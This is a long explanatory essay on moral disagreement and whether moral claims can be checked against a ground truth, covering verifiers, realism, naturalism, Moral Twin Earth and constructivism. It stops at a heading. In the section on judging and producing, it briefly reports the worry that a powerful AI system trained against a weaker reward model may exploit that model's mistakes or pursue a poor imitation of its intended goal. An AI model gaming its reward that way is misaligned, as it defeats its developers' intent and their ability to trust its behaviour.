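# Moral disagreement and whether moral claims can be checked against a ground truth

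## What it would take to check a moral claim

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right or wrong, good or bad, just or unjust. People in the same society disagree about capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat, and societies have differed over practices as grave as infanticide. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what follows from this disagreement. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Many later philosophers have rejected that inference, since people have also disagreed about the age of the Earth, and that doesn't show that it has no age.

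Whether moral claims can be checked is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether anything makes them true, and how anyone could know. A mathematician can use a computer program to check whether each step of a proof follows, and a programmer can run a test to check whether a program's output is right. Both checks rely on a ground truth, a standard that makes a verdict correct or incorrect and does not depend on the verdict itself. It is much less clear that moral claims have a ground truth, and the philosophers who think they do disagree about what it is.

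In a case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Jane thinks that eating meat from factory farms is wrong, and Eric denies it. They agree on all the non-moral facts, including how tightly the farms pack the animals, what the animals probably feel, how much money the system saves, and what difference one customer makes. More evidence about these facts therefore can't settle their dispute. Many real moral disputes are different because the parties hold different beliefs about the facts. Two people may differ over the death penalty only because they differ over its effects, and then better evidence could lead them to agree.

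They could still disagree on more than one question that a visit to the farm would not settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, most contemporary arguments against eating meat start from the claim that producing meat is wrong and conclude that eating it is wrong too. So Eric may think that the farms do nothing wrong, or he may agree that they do but deny that this makes it wrong to buy the sausages.

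### What makes a good verifier

A verifier is a procedure that takes a claim, with any supporting evidence, and accepts or rejects it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives an example. Four hundred students want one hundred dormitory places, and the Dean has listed pairs of students who must not both get in. Trying every combination to find a suitable hundred is hopeless, because there are more combinations than atoms in the known universe. But a person could check a proposed hundred in an afternoon by looking for each of its 4,950 pairs on the Dean's list.

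The claim here is that a suitable group exists, and the suggested list of names is its certificate, a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates.

A verifier is sound if it accepts only correct claims, and complete if it can accept every correct claim. The dormitory check is sound because a list passes only if it names a hundred compatible students. It is complete because whenever such a group exists, a list of its members will pass.

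A faulty check can be unsound or incomplete. A clerk who reads only the first fifty names will pass every good list but also some bad ones, so his method is complete but unsound. A second clerk checks every pair but, out of prejudice, also rejects any list with two students from the same town. She never passes a bad list. But if the applicants come from only sixty towns, every list of a hundred includes two students from the same town, so she never passes a good list either, and her method is sound but incomplete. Even a perfect clerk who rejects a list has shown only that this list fails, and a different hundred students might pass.

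Lecture notes in Queen's University's *The Class NP* (2018) put both properties into one line. An algorithm V verifies a set A if

A = {w : V accepts ⟨w, s⟩ for some string s}.

Here w is the problem (the applicants and the Dean's list) and s is the certificate. Soundness means that everything V accepts belongs to A, and completeness means that V can accept everything in A. By this definition, every procedure verifies the set of things it accepts, so verification would be trivial without an independent standard. We can call V a good verifier of the dormitory problem only if that problem is defined without mentioning V. Similarly, a committee that ruled on meat-eating would verify whatever it approved of, but Jane and Eric want to know whether its approval has anything to do with right and wrong.

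Proof checkers such as Lean apply the dormitory idea to mathematics, with a theorem as the claim and a proof as the certificate. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a tick beside a theorem means that Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking, has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in force. The formal statement may still not capture what the mathematician had in mind.

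Proof checkers can have bugs. One remedy is the de Bruijn criterion, which Paulson (2022) discusses in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. The system stores the whole proof so that an independent program can recheck it. That program can be small even when the proof runs to several megabytes, since it has only a few logical rules to enforce, and anyone who doubts the result can use a program they trust. Lean now has an independent checker, described in *Lean4Lean* (2026), that runs between 20% and 50% slower than Lean's own and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Work on it exposed a soundness bug and led to a fix, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Lean4Lean* (2024).

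Software tests are weaker. A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the answers she expects. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, she can prove it correct by trying them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that Edsger Dijkstra knew this, although he remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. A tester who doesn't try every input is like the clerk who reads fifty names, because a faulty program may pass her tests as well as a correct one.

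With all of these verifiers, strong or weak, people who disagree about the answer agree beforehand on what would settle it, which matters for ethics. For example, two colleagues who disagree about a housing list can both check it against the Dean's.

### Fact, access, method, confirmation

To ask whether anyone can check a moral claim is to ask four things at once.

1. Fact: is there a correct answer?
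2. Access: can anyone know it?
3. Method: can a procedure find it reliably?
4. Confirmation: can we confirm that the procedure is reliable?

A question can have a correct answer that nobody can find, and this is not specific to moral questions. Some exact number of people were inside the walls of Rome on the morning Julius Caesar died, but nobody will ever know it, because no surviving record would let a historian work it out.

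Someone can have access to an answer even when there is no practical method for finding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, there are numbers of around 400 digits whose prime factors nobody knows and nobody could realistically find with any combination of existing computers and algorithms. Yet a person who makes a number that size by multiplying two enormous primes knows its factors, while a stranger given only the number would have no practical way to find them.

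A person can have a reliable method without knowing that it is reliable. A thermometer from the back of a drawer may be accurate to a tenth of a degree, but its owner cannot tell until he puts it in melting ice or beside a thermometer he already trusts. Calibration means measuring how reliable a judge or instrument is by comparing its judgments or readings with answers that we know in some other way.

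In ethics, there can be a wide gap between what is true and what we can find out. If moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, everyone could be mistaken about them, so wanting moral facts to be objective conflicts with wanting guaranteed knowledge of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* makes this point. Facts that do depend on what people think may be easier to know. The entry gives the example of a diamond worth $1,000. Its value depends on what people think of it, and anyone can find it out.

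Confirmation is harder still. Suppose that Jane and Eric agree to let a wise friend decide for them. To find out whether she judges well, they would need to compare her past judgments with the right answers. They would agree on how well she had judged cruelty to children, but not on how well she had judged eating meat. Sayre-McCord (2013) argues in *Realism, Moral* that any attempt to find out whether someone's beliefs respond to the truth relies on a view of what the truth is. He adds that this holds for non-moral beliefs as much as for moral ones, so the problem is not unique to ethics. It causes more trouble there, though, because people checking a thermometer don't disagree about the melting point of ice.

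### The main views

Metaethical theories give different answers to the question of fact, and the answers to the other three change accordingly.

| View | What it makes of Jane's claim |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | Some moral claims are true, and their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes or endorsement, so either Jane or Eric is mistaken. |
| Constructivism | A moral claim is correct if a specified procedure of reasoning or choice would yield it, so Jane is right if that procedure would condemn eating the meat. |
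| Relativism | Moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group, so Jane and Eric may both be right by their own standards. |
| Expressivism | Moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not describe moral facts, so Jane and Eric are at odds in roughly the way that people with opposed plans are. |
| Error theory | Moral claims try to state facts of a kind that does not exist, so no claim that ascribes a moral property is true, Jane's included. |

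Labels such as "realist" and "relativist" are less precise than a table suggests. The philosopher Crispin Wright once complained that calling oneself a realist about ethics tells most philosophical audiences very little. Nor are realism and relativism strict opposites. Someone who believes that different duties bind different castes, and that this is simply how the universe is, would be a relativist who believes in objective moral facts.

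### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers test claims by reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments to one another until they cohere. The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed the method and gave it that name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and some of its advocates think it is the only defensible one.

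Checking a moral claim begins with considered judgments, the ones a person makes when she is well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain those judgments and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she has to revise or reject one of them.

Suppose Eric is sure it would be wrong to keep a dog in a crate too small to turn round in just to save money. One principle that would explain his certainty is that it is wrong to cause an animal serious suffering for a small benefit. Given the facts he and Jane both accept, the farm that produced his bacon also violates this principle. Eric can change his mind about the farm, decide he was wrong about the dog, or narrow the principle, perhaps to animals that people have taken into their homes. If he narrows it, he needs a reason why a home should make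 such a difference to what an animal may suffer, and that reason will have implications of its own.

If Eric only makes his existing opinions consistent, he reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. To reach the wide equilibrium that Rawls favoured, Eric must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology, biology or economics, and he must be open to revising any of his judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach it. Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, added that a background theory supports a principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgments that already favoured the principle. If Jane defends her view with a theory of animal minds that she believes only because she is certain the farms are wrong, the theory gives her view no extra support.

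Daniels's rule is about as close as reflective equilibrium comes to an outside check. The method mainly tests coherence. Eric can use it to discover that two of his convictions conflict, and that may change his mind. But an informed, calm and disinterested person can still be confidently and badly wrong, and coherence with a bad starting point gives little reason to accept a view. Jane and Eric might also each work out a position thoroughly and disagree as much as they did before. A course handout from Harvard University notes that Rawls assumed neither that anyone will reach a final equilibrium nor that there is only one.

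### Judging and producing

Artificial intelligence has given the question a practical side. Developers often train an AI system with a reward model, a second model that learns from human ratings to score the system's outputs. The system then learns to produce whatever scores well. Some writers on AI risk fear that as such a system grows more powerful, its skills will carry over to new situations but its training in what people want will not, and it will end up pursuing a poor imitation of the goal its developers intended.

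In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued on his website that a system's grasp of values should generalise further than its capabilities, because judging outcomes is easier than producing them. As evidence, he notes that reward models work even though they are often just a small addition to a much larger model, that language models already sort ethical from unethical situations in a way that is not obviously worse than people's, and that children know what they want long before they can bring it about. He adds that a judge can be cautious, since treating an uncertain outcome as bad is usually safe, whereas an agent that has to get something done cannot deal with uncertainty so simply. He also appeals to the theory of computation, where verifying a proof can take vastly less work than finding one. He takes this to be a basic feature of the world and thinks the difference between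 values and capabilities follows it to some extent.

Most of these reasons do not depend on the comparison with proofs, and they give real grounds for thinking that AI systems can learn what people value. The comparison is weaker. Problems are in NP because their solutions can be checked quickly, so examples from NP cannot show how common quick checking is elsewhere. For example, the claim that a large program has no security holes has no obvious short certificate. Jane and Eric also both find it easy to judge a factory farm, but that does not show that either of them judges it correctly.

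The argument works best when someone has already settled whose values are in question. A model that had learned Jane's outlook could predict whether she would object to a new kind of farm, and Jane could say whether the prediction was correct. Her considered reaction would be the ground truth about her values, but Eric would have no reason to accept it as an answer to whether the farm is wrong. Millidge does not claim otherwise. He thinks immense problems remain in deciding which values to give an AI, whether an aggregate of many people's preferences or some set of universal values. He also concedes that a powerful system trained directly against a weaker reward model may find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

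## Realism: moral facts that judgments can get right or wrong

Realists think that either Jane or Eric is mistaken, whatever their neighbours think. People ordinarily talk as realists would expect. If Eric gave up bacon after years of arguing with Jane, he would say that he used to be wrong, which he wouldn't say about coming to like olives. Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher who raised some of the most influential doubts about moral facts, granted that people talk this way in the 1977 book that begins with the chapter *Ethics and observation*. He noted that people respond to a moral remark with "That's true!" and claim to know that they shouldn't break a promise.

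A person can also think that a whole community is mistaken. "Everyone here accepts these farms, and everyone here is wrong" may be false, but it doesn't contradict itself. It would contradict itself if "wrong" meant only "what people here disapprove of".

Besides, Eric already accepts standards that don't depend on his wishes. He thinks he ought to believe the evidence about what pigs feel, although he would rather not. Sayre-McCord notes that critics of moral facts are in a similar position, because they claim that their own arguments really are good. Anyone who accepts such a standard for arguments needs a reason to reject one for actions. Sayre-McCord calls this a promissory note and not yet an argument, since moral standards may have a troublesome feature that standards of reasoning lack.

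Realism is therefore a natural starting point, though it may still be false. Confident people have often been wrong about what exists, and some philosophers take the persistence of moral disagreement as a reason to doubt realism. If realism is true, moral claims are hard to check, because neither Jane's conviction, nor a majority vote, nor the outcome of a fair discussion can make her claim true. Realists disagree about what kind of fact a verifier would have to track.

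### Facts that cause nothing

Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are different in kind from the facts the natural sciences study. G. E. Moore gave the view its classic form in 1903, and Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon have defended versions of it in this century. Suppose a scientist describes Eric's farm completely, down to the ammonia in the air and the stress hormones in the pigs' blood. On their view, she hasn't said whether any of it matters or what anyone has reason to do about it. Enoch argues that natural and moral properties are just too different for one to be the other.

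According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, philosophers have drawn the line between natural and non-natural properties in at least eight ways. On many of these, non-natural properties have no causal powers. A thermometer works because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. If wrongness has no causal powers, nobody can build an instrument that responds to it.

Most philosophers accept that the moral supervenes on the natural, which means that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some natural respect. If one farm is wrong and another isn't, then the cages, the animals or the owners must differ somehow. So if there are moral facts, there is a function f that takes a full natural description of an act and returns the correct verdict, and a device that computed f would be a perfect verifier. But other functions return the same verdicts as f about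 murder, promises and dogs, and different verdicts about pigs. Someone who built a device for each function could not tell by observation which one was right, because the wrongness of the farm, over and above its natural features, would make no observable difference.

A moral fact could exist even if nobody has a mechanical test for it. Rome had a definite population in Caesar's time, although we have no usable record of it. Non-natural wrongness differs in that it would never leave a record of any kind.

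Non-naturalists therefore look for another kind of evidence, and many appeal to self-evidence. In the usual modern sense, a claim is self-evident if understanding it properly is enough to justify believing it. "Killing innocent people for entertainment is wrong" is a plausible example. A self-evident claim need not be obvious, because understanding it properly may take long reflection, and a person can understand it and still not believe it. An intuition, here, is a judgment that a claim is true, reached by considering the claim itself rather than inferring it from others. Some intuitionists compare this to grasping that 2 + 2 = 4. Others compare it to sight, and say that someone who watches a bully beat a defenceless child can simply see that the bully is doing wrong. The comparison with sight is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrongness causes nothing, since we see things by being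 affected by them.

To check her claim in this way, Jane could start from two principles that seem self-evident to her: that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small benefit, whoever suffers, and that it is wrong to pay people to do wrong. She adds the facts about the farm that Eric also accepts, and it follows that he shouldn't buy the bacon. Anyone can check that the conclusion follows, so only the two principles are open to doubt. Eric says he fully understands the first one, but it seems to him true of people and dogs and not of pigs.

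Jane can look for signs that Eric's judgment is unreliable. He may be tired, he may have misread the principle, and he likes bacon, which may bias him. Courts exclude jurors with a stake in the verdict because of a similar concern about bias. But suppose that Eric is rested, has read the principle carefully, and gave up bacon years ago on his doctor's orders. Then the only evidence that he doesn't properly understand the principle is that he rejects it, and he could say the same about Jane's accepting it.

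In *Epistemology, Moral*, Sayre-McCord (2013) defends using intuitions as evidence. He argues that if we took no moral conviction at face value, nothing could count as evidence for any moral view. Every field has to rely on some of its own claims, as physicists do when they use observations of the physical world to justify their theories about it. Shafer-Landau accordingly thinks that we gain moral knowledge by intuition and reflective equilibrium. He calls himself a non-naturalist for that reason, even though he believes that natural facts fully constitute moral facts.

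The comparison with physics is imperfect because physicists can explain how the world affects their observations. If wrongness affects nothing, it did not shape Jane's or Eric's intuitions, and their reliability would be an extraordinary coincidence. Enoch answers that moral beliefs can match moral facts without being caused by them, because evolution led us to value survival and survival is generally good. His critics point out that this last claim is itself a moral premise.

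### Facts that science could find

To check Jane's claim, we need to know which property wrongness is and find out whether eating the meat has it. Non-naturalists can say that we recognise wrongness when we encounter it, but they struggle to explain how we detect it. Naturalists hold that moral properties are natural properties, so we can detect them as we detect other natural properties. They find it harder to say which natural properties these are.

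Naturalism is one of the most popular views in metaethics, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes attempts to define it as "a bit of a muddle". Roughly, naturalists think we can investigate moral facts with broadly scientific methods. Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, known as the Cornell realists, compare goodness with health. No short description covers every healthy body, but doctors can recognise health by its usual causes, such as food and the absence of disease, and its usual effects, such as energy and long life. Boyd thinks goodness also has usual causes, such as honesty and pleasure, and usual effects, such as flourishing and political peace.

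A sceptic will object that nobody can use these signs without already having beliefs about what goodness does. Boyd replies that scientists also rely on background beliefs, and that they justify those beliefs and their theories together, by how well they fit each other and the evidence. *Science, Ethics and Observation* (Lenman 2013) quotes a passage in which Boyd suggests treating moral intuitions like scientific ones. An experienced engineer may sense that a bridge is unsafe before she can say why, and we trust her because her training has taught her how bridges behave.

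Peter Railton, who shares much of this outlook, begins with what is good for a particular person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels terrible but doesn't realise he is dehydrated. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him, whether or not he wants them. Critics reply that knowing everything might drive a person mad, which would make his advice worthless. Railton then defines right action by a standard that takes everyone's interests equally into account. He thinks this standard helps to explain events, since a society that neglects some people's interests may be more prone to revolution. Investigators could look for such effects, but this would be little help to Jane, because pigs don't revolt when their interests are neglected.

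### Checking Jane's claim by measuring welfare

Suppose a naturalist proposes that an act is wrong if and only if another act available to the agent would have left more welfare in the world, counting people and animals alike. This is cruder than anything Boyd or Railton defends, but it makes the procedure easy to see.

Eric is choosing between a year of bacon and a year of beans. Let n be the average number of extra pigs that the farm raises because he buys bacon, s the amount by which such a pig's life is worse than no life at all, and b what Eric gains in pleasure and money. If we ignore everyone else, his buying bacon is wrong if and only if

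n × s > b.

With invented figures of n = 0.5, s = 100 and b = 20, the pigs lose 50 units of welfare and Eric gains 20, so Jane is right. If researchers discovered that pigs suffer much less than anyone had thought, and that s was only 30, the pigs would lose 15 units and Eric would be right.

Measuring s and b on one scale would be extremely difficult, but the difficulty is a familiar one. Jane and Eric already agree on the non-moral facts, so they should agree on the result. Under this match, Jane's claim has a ground truth that a careful researcher could find without making any moral judgments.

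Eric will object to the match itself, because other naturalists could take the same farm and figures and measure something else. David Copp, for example, identifies goodness with being conducive to social cooperation.

| Property matched to "wrong" | What a researcher would measure | Verdict on Eric's bacon |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the total welfare of people and animals | A loss of 50 for the pigs against a gain of 20 for Eric | Wrong |
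| Lowering the total welfare of people | A gain of 20 for Eric | Not wrong |
| Undermining cooperation between people | Whether the meat trade makes people harder to live and work with | Probably not wrong |

A researcher could check the answer in each row, and Jane and Eric could accept every measurement in the table. More accurate figures would improve each answer but wouldn't show which row is about wrongness.

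Moore turned this worry into an argument. "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is a closed question, because anyone who understands the words knows the answer. "This lowers total welfare, but is it wrong?" seems open, because someone can understand every word and still wonder. Moore concluded that a moral property is never identical with a natural one. Most philosophers now think that the argument fails against the naturalism of Boyd and Brink. Harman pointed out that someone who knew no chemistry could use the same reasoning to "prove" that water isn't H₂O. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still name the same property. Part of Moore's point survives, because naturalists can't match moral properties to natural ones by definition alone and have to do it some other way.

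The philosopher Frank Jackson argues that wrongness must be a natural property. Let N₁ be the natural features of one wrong act, N₂ the features of another, and so on through every possible wrong act. Let N be the property of having N₁ or N₂ or any of the others. Given supervenience, any act with N must be wrong, and any wrong act must have N. If two properties that necessarily go together are the same property, then wrongness is N, and N is natural. Critics deny that necessarily going together makes two properties the same. All triangles have three sides and three angles, they say, but having three sides is not the same property as having three angles. Others doubt that a property defined by such a long list of alternatives is natural.

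Even if the argument works, it does not help Jane check her claim, because nobody could draw up the list without already knowing which acts are wrong. Jackson separately proposes to identify the properties by starting from the commonplaces that users of moral words accept, improving them through criticism and debate until they settle, and then looking for the natural properties that make the settled set true. This depends on debate leading people to agree. If Jane's settled commonplaces cover pigs and Eric's do not, they may end up with different properties.

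### Boyd's theory of reference and Moral Twin Earth

Chemists could discover that water is H₂O because people had long been drinking it and calling it "water", so there were samples to analyse. Boyd thinks that moral words are connected to the world in much the same way. On his causal theory, a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, meaning that contact with the property tends, over time, to make what people say with the word more nearly true of it.

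If Boyd is right, we can study the match itself empirically. Suppose historians traced how people used "wrong" over several centuries and found that whenever people learned more about who could suffer, they extended the word, from cruelty to neighbours to cruelty to strangers, slaves and dogs. That would be evidence that suffering regulates the word. Eric would then be misusing his own word, like someone who insists that whales are fish.

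Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the most influential objection. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours except that its rivers contain a different compound, XYZ, which people there call "water". When one of them says "I have a cup of water", she isn't mistaken, because her word refers to XYZ. An Earthling who says that the same cup contains no water doesn't contradict her.

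Moral Twin Earth is an imagined planet where people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, to blame and to decide what to do, as we do, but where a different property regulates the words. In the version in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a philosophy blog post, maximising happiness regulates "right" on Earth, while on the other planet the regulating property might be respect for duties that rational beings owe to one another. If Jane goes there from Earth and says that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and a local man, Twin Eric, says that it isn't, then on the causal theory they are like the speakers with the cups. Their words refer to different properties, so both may be speaking truly, and they have nothing to disagree about. Yet it seems plain that they disagree. If so, moral words do not work as Boyd thinks.

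The objection also matters on Earth. If suffering regulates "wrong" in Jane's circle and something else regulates it in Eric's, Boyd's theory makes both right. Some relativists have welcomed this result and cited the theory in support of their view. The abstract of *Normative realism* raises the same difficulty: people who differ deeply about where a moral word applies may not be using it to refer to the same property, and it is unclear how a realist can show that they are.

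Some naturalists accept that the two peoples do not disagree. According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), several critics of Horgan and Timmons recommend this response to realists, who then have to explain why the two peoples seem to disagree. One suggestion is that Jane and Twin Eric are at odds about what to do, even if they are not contradicting each other. For example, they would still argue about the menu if they had to plan a dinner together.

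Others distrust the intuition. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk it in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. A later critic doubts that people's reactions to either Putnam's Twin Earth or Moral Twin Earth are stable enough to support any conclusion.

Some philosophers have instead revised the theory of reference. Copp tried to adapt it, but Horgan and Timmons replied in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that his efforts only made the difficulty plainer. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) discusses an alternative from Brink, who ties moral words to whatever properties matter when people justify their conduct to one another. Sayre-McCord suggests in *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) that moral words pick out the kinds of thing that are normatively significant, and that we discover these kinds through moral theory rather than by deferring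 to scientists. On either account, Jane and Twin Eric could be trying to name the same thing, in which case they really do disagree.

This repair makes the match harder to check by observation. If historians can settle what "wrong" refers to by studying how people use it, two communities may turn out to be talking about different things. If "wrong" refers to whatever is truly significant, the communities can disagree, but then someone has to work out what is truly significant, which is the question Jane and Eric began with. Naturalists can accept this. Some say that goodness is a natural property that only the word "goodness" picks out, and that nobody should expect a translation. This view is coherent, but it gives researchers only signs of goodness to look for, not a formula like n × s > b.

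Non-naturalists have a version of the same problem. The philosopher Matti Eklund has argued that they need to explain why two communities that use moral words to guide action in the same way must refer to the same non-natural property.

### Do moral facts explain what we observe?

Harman asked whether anyone can test moral principles as scientists test theirs. He began with the principle that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than the reverse. It gives the right answer when an emergency room doctor must either save five patients or use everything she has on a sixth. But suppose that five patients each need an organ, and a healthy man is in the hospital for routine tests. By this principle, the doctor should cut him up for his organs. Most people reject this, which counts against the principle. But Harman points out that the case tests the principle only against people's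 feelings about an imagined example, while scientists can also test a theory against the world.

Harman compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by turns a corner, sees some children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and thinks, "That's wrong." Both judgments are immediate, and both depend on beliefs the observer already has. But the best explanation of the physicist's thought includes the proton, which caused the trail she saw. We can explain the passer-by's thought, Harman argued, with only the fire, the cat and her moral upbringing, and whether the act really was wrong seems irrelevant.

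In Harman's example, a passer-by sees children burning a cat and thinks it is wrong. "Observation" can mean either what she observes or the event of her observing it. A moral principle may explain why burning the cat is wrong, but it doesn't seem to explain why she had the thought. Harman considered the possibility that the children burned the cat because it was wrong, which would make the wrongness a cause of what she saw. He replied that their belief that it was wrong would explain their behaviour just as well.

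Sturgeon answered with a test, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quote. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, then the fact would still have held had the assumption been false. To apply the test here, we ask whether the passer-by would still have thought the act wrong if it hadn't been. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Sturgeon reasoned that the act is wrong because it is gratuitous cruelty, so if it hadn't been wrong, it wouldn't have been gratuitous cruelty. The children might have been stroking the cat instead, and then she wouldn't have thought they were doing wrong. Sturgeon also argued that moral facts explain events. For example, Hitler's depravity helps explain what he ordered, and the oppressiveness of American slavery helps explain the growth of the movement against it.

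Harman imagines that the children still burn the cat, with every natural fact the same, but that doing so isn't wrong. Sturgeon instead asks what would have to be different for the act not to be wrong, and concludes that the children would have to be doing something else. If burning the cat is in fact wrong and moral facts supervene on natural facts, Harman's scenario is impossible, which favours Sturgeon. But Sturgeon assumes that cruelty makes an act wrong, and someone who doubts that there are any moral facts won't accept that.

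Jane and Eric could apply Sturgeon's test to their own judgments. If Jane saw a farm where the pigs root about in open woodland, she might withdraw her objection, which would suggest that her judgment responds to suffering. If Eric saw a farm that poisons its workers, he would condemn it, because his judgment responds to harm to people. Each of them could say, "I think it's wrong because it is wrong." The test can identify a judge who would condemn a farm whatever happened there, but it can't show which of them is responding to wrongness.

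Harman allowed that there could still be moral facts. He noted that the average American never causes anything, yet we have evidence about the average American because facts about the average reduce to facts about individual Americans. If moral facts reduced to natural facts that explain what we observe, we could have evidence for them too. He objected that nobody had given a reduction precise enough to assess. Many philosophers who use his argument today accept that naturalists can answer it and direct it at non-naturalists instead, but a naturalist who answers it still has to explain which natural facts are the moral ones.

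Non-naturalists mostly reject the demand that moral facts explain observations. They say moral thinking is about what ought to happen, so we shouldn't expect it to explain what does happen. Enoch argues that we are entitled to believe in whatever we can't do without when we deliberate about how to act, just as we are entitled to believe in whatever we can't do without when we explain things. Some critics ask why our needing a belief should make it likely to be true. Non-naturalists also argue that the demand may undermine itself. It would limit us to believing in properties that help to explain our experience, and it isn't clear that *being a good explanation* is one of them.

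### The realist's answers to the four questions

Realists hold that moral questions can have correct answers, though they needn't claim that every moral question has one. Harman observed that it may be unclear whether a door that is slightly ajar is open, although doors really do open and shut. "Wrong" may have borderline cases too, and accepting a single slice of bacon out of politeness might be one.

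Most realists believe that people know a good deal about right and wrong, for example that it is wrong to burn cats for fun, though none can guarantee that people will discover every moral fact. Naturalists can explain this knowledge as the result of ordinary contact with the world. Non-naturalists have more to explain, because on most versions of their view moral facts have no causal effect on anyone's mind.

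A naturalist who has decided which natural property matches a moral one can offer a reliable procedure for finding the moral facts. In the welfare example, the procedure was to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a third. Non-naturalists offer careful reflection, which has no fixed steps and doesn't always lead two people to the same conclusion.

We can partly check whether the procedure is reliable by trying it on cases that nobody disputes. A standard that counted only human welfare would permit the children to burn the cat if they enjoyed it enough and nobody else minded, so Eric can't use the second row of the table as it stands. But he could extend it to the kinds of animal that people keep as pets, much as he could have done with the dog. The new standard agrees with Eric and Jane in every case where they agree with each other, and it still permits eating bacon. If Jane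 thinks he drew the line to suit himself, she will have to argue for that, because no measurement of the pigs will show it.

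## Constructivism: correctness as the outcome of a procedure

Jane and Eric can't settle where to draw the line between animals by measurement alone. A realist thinks there is a right place anyway, while a constructivist thinks the right place is wherever a specified procedure of reasoning or choice would put it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), the term "constructivism" entered moral theory in 1980 with lectures by Rawls. He worried about disputes in which both sides claim to know the moral truth and each accuses the other of being blind to it. Jane and Eric reached that point over a principle that seemed self-evident to her but not to him. Rawls thought people in this position should stop appealing to moral facts that one of them supposedly sees better, and should reason as equals to reach agreement on what to do.

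### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compared three kinds of procedure. He illustrated one with two people who want to share a cake equally, so one of them cuts it and the other chooses first. The cutter gets whatever is left, so he does best by cutting the cake in half. Equal shares are the fair result regardless of how the cake is divided, and this method is sure to produce them.

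A criminal trial also has a right result that does not depend on the procedure, since the jury should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee this, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.

Gambling is different because there is no standard for the right result apart from the procedure. Suppose several people place a series of fair bets, meaning that they bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and nobody can expect to gain on average. However the money ends up, the distribution is fair, or at least not unfair. Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

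For a realist, moral reasoning is like a trial. Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* quotes Enoch's description of constructivists as trying to generalise from the gambling case to a whole class of moral facts.

The comparison with gambling is imperfect because most constructivists appeal to procedures that nobody has carried out, and ask what the result would be. Rawls noted that bets make a distribution fair only if people actually place them, so Ann can't take Bill's ten pounds on the grounds that he might have lost it to her in a fair game. We also can't say who would have won a dice game that nobody played, because the dice could have fallen either way. A hypothetical procedure can therefore make a claim correct only if it would give the same result every time someone ran it properly.

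### Does approval detect rightness or create it?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about ideal judges. Consider this statement:

An act is wrong if and only if ideal judges would disapprove of it.

A realist and a constructivist can both accept that ideal judges would endorse all and only the correct moral claims. Similarly, a perfect doctor diagnoses measles in all and only the people who have it, and a lottery draw picks out all and only the winning tickets. But the patients had measles before the doctor arrived, whereas the draw is what makes a ticket a winner. Wright calls this a difference in the order of determination. A realist thinks that ideal judges are like the doctor and detect which claims are already correct, while a constructivist thinks that they are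 like the draw and make claims correct by endorsing them.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard draws the same distinction in other words. She uses "substantive realism" for what this report calls moral realism, the view that some procedures are correct because they track moral truths that exist independently of those procedures. She defends the view that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

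On her account the ideal procedure can't give a wrong answer, any more than the draw can pick the wrong winner. But someone working out what the procedure would yield can make mistakes, just as someone can misread the winning number. Jane's claim would therefore still have a ground truth that doesn't depend on what Jane, Eric or an actual committee concludes. That ground truth doesn't have to vary from person to person, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can deny that moral facts are independent of minds and still hold that they are the same for everyone.

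Wright added the condition that we must be able to describe the ideal judges without presupposing which acts are wrong. We can do something like this for colour, since we can describe daylight and normal eyesight without first deciding which things are red. Wright doubted that we can do it in ethics, because the question of who is fit to judge moral questions seems to be a moral question too.

### An ideal observer

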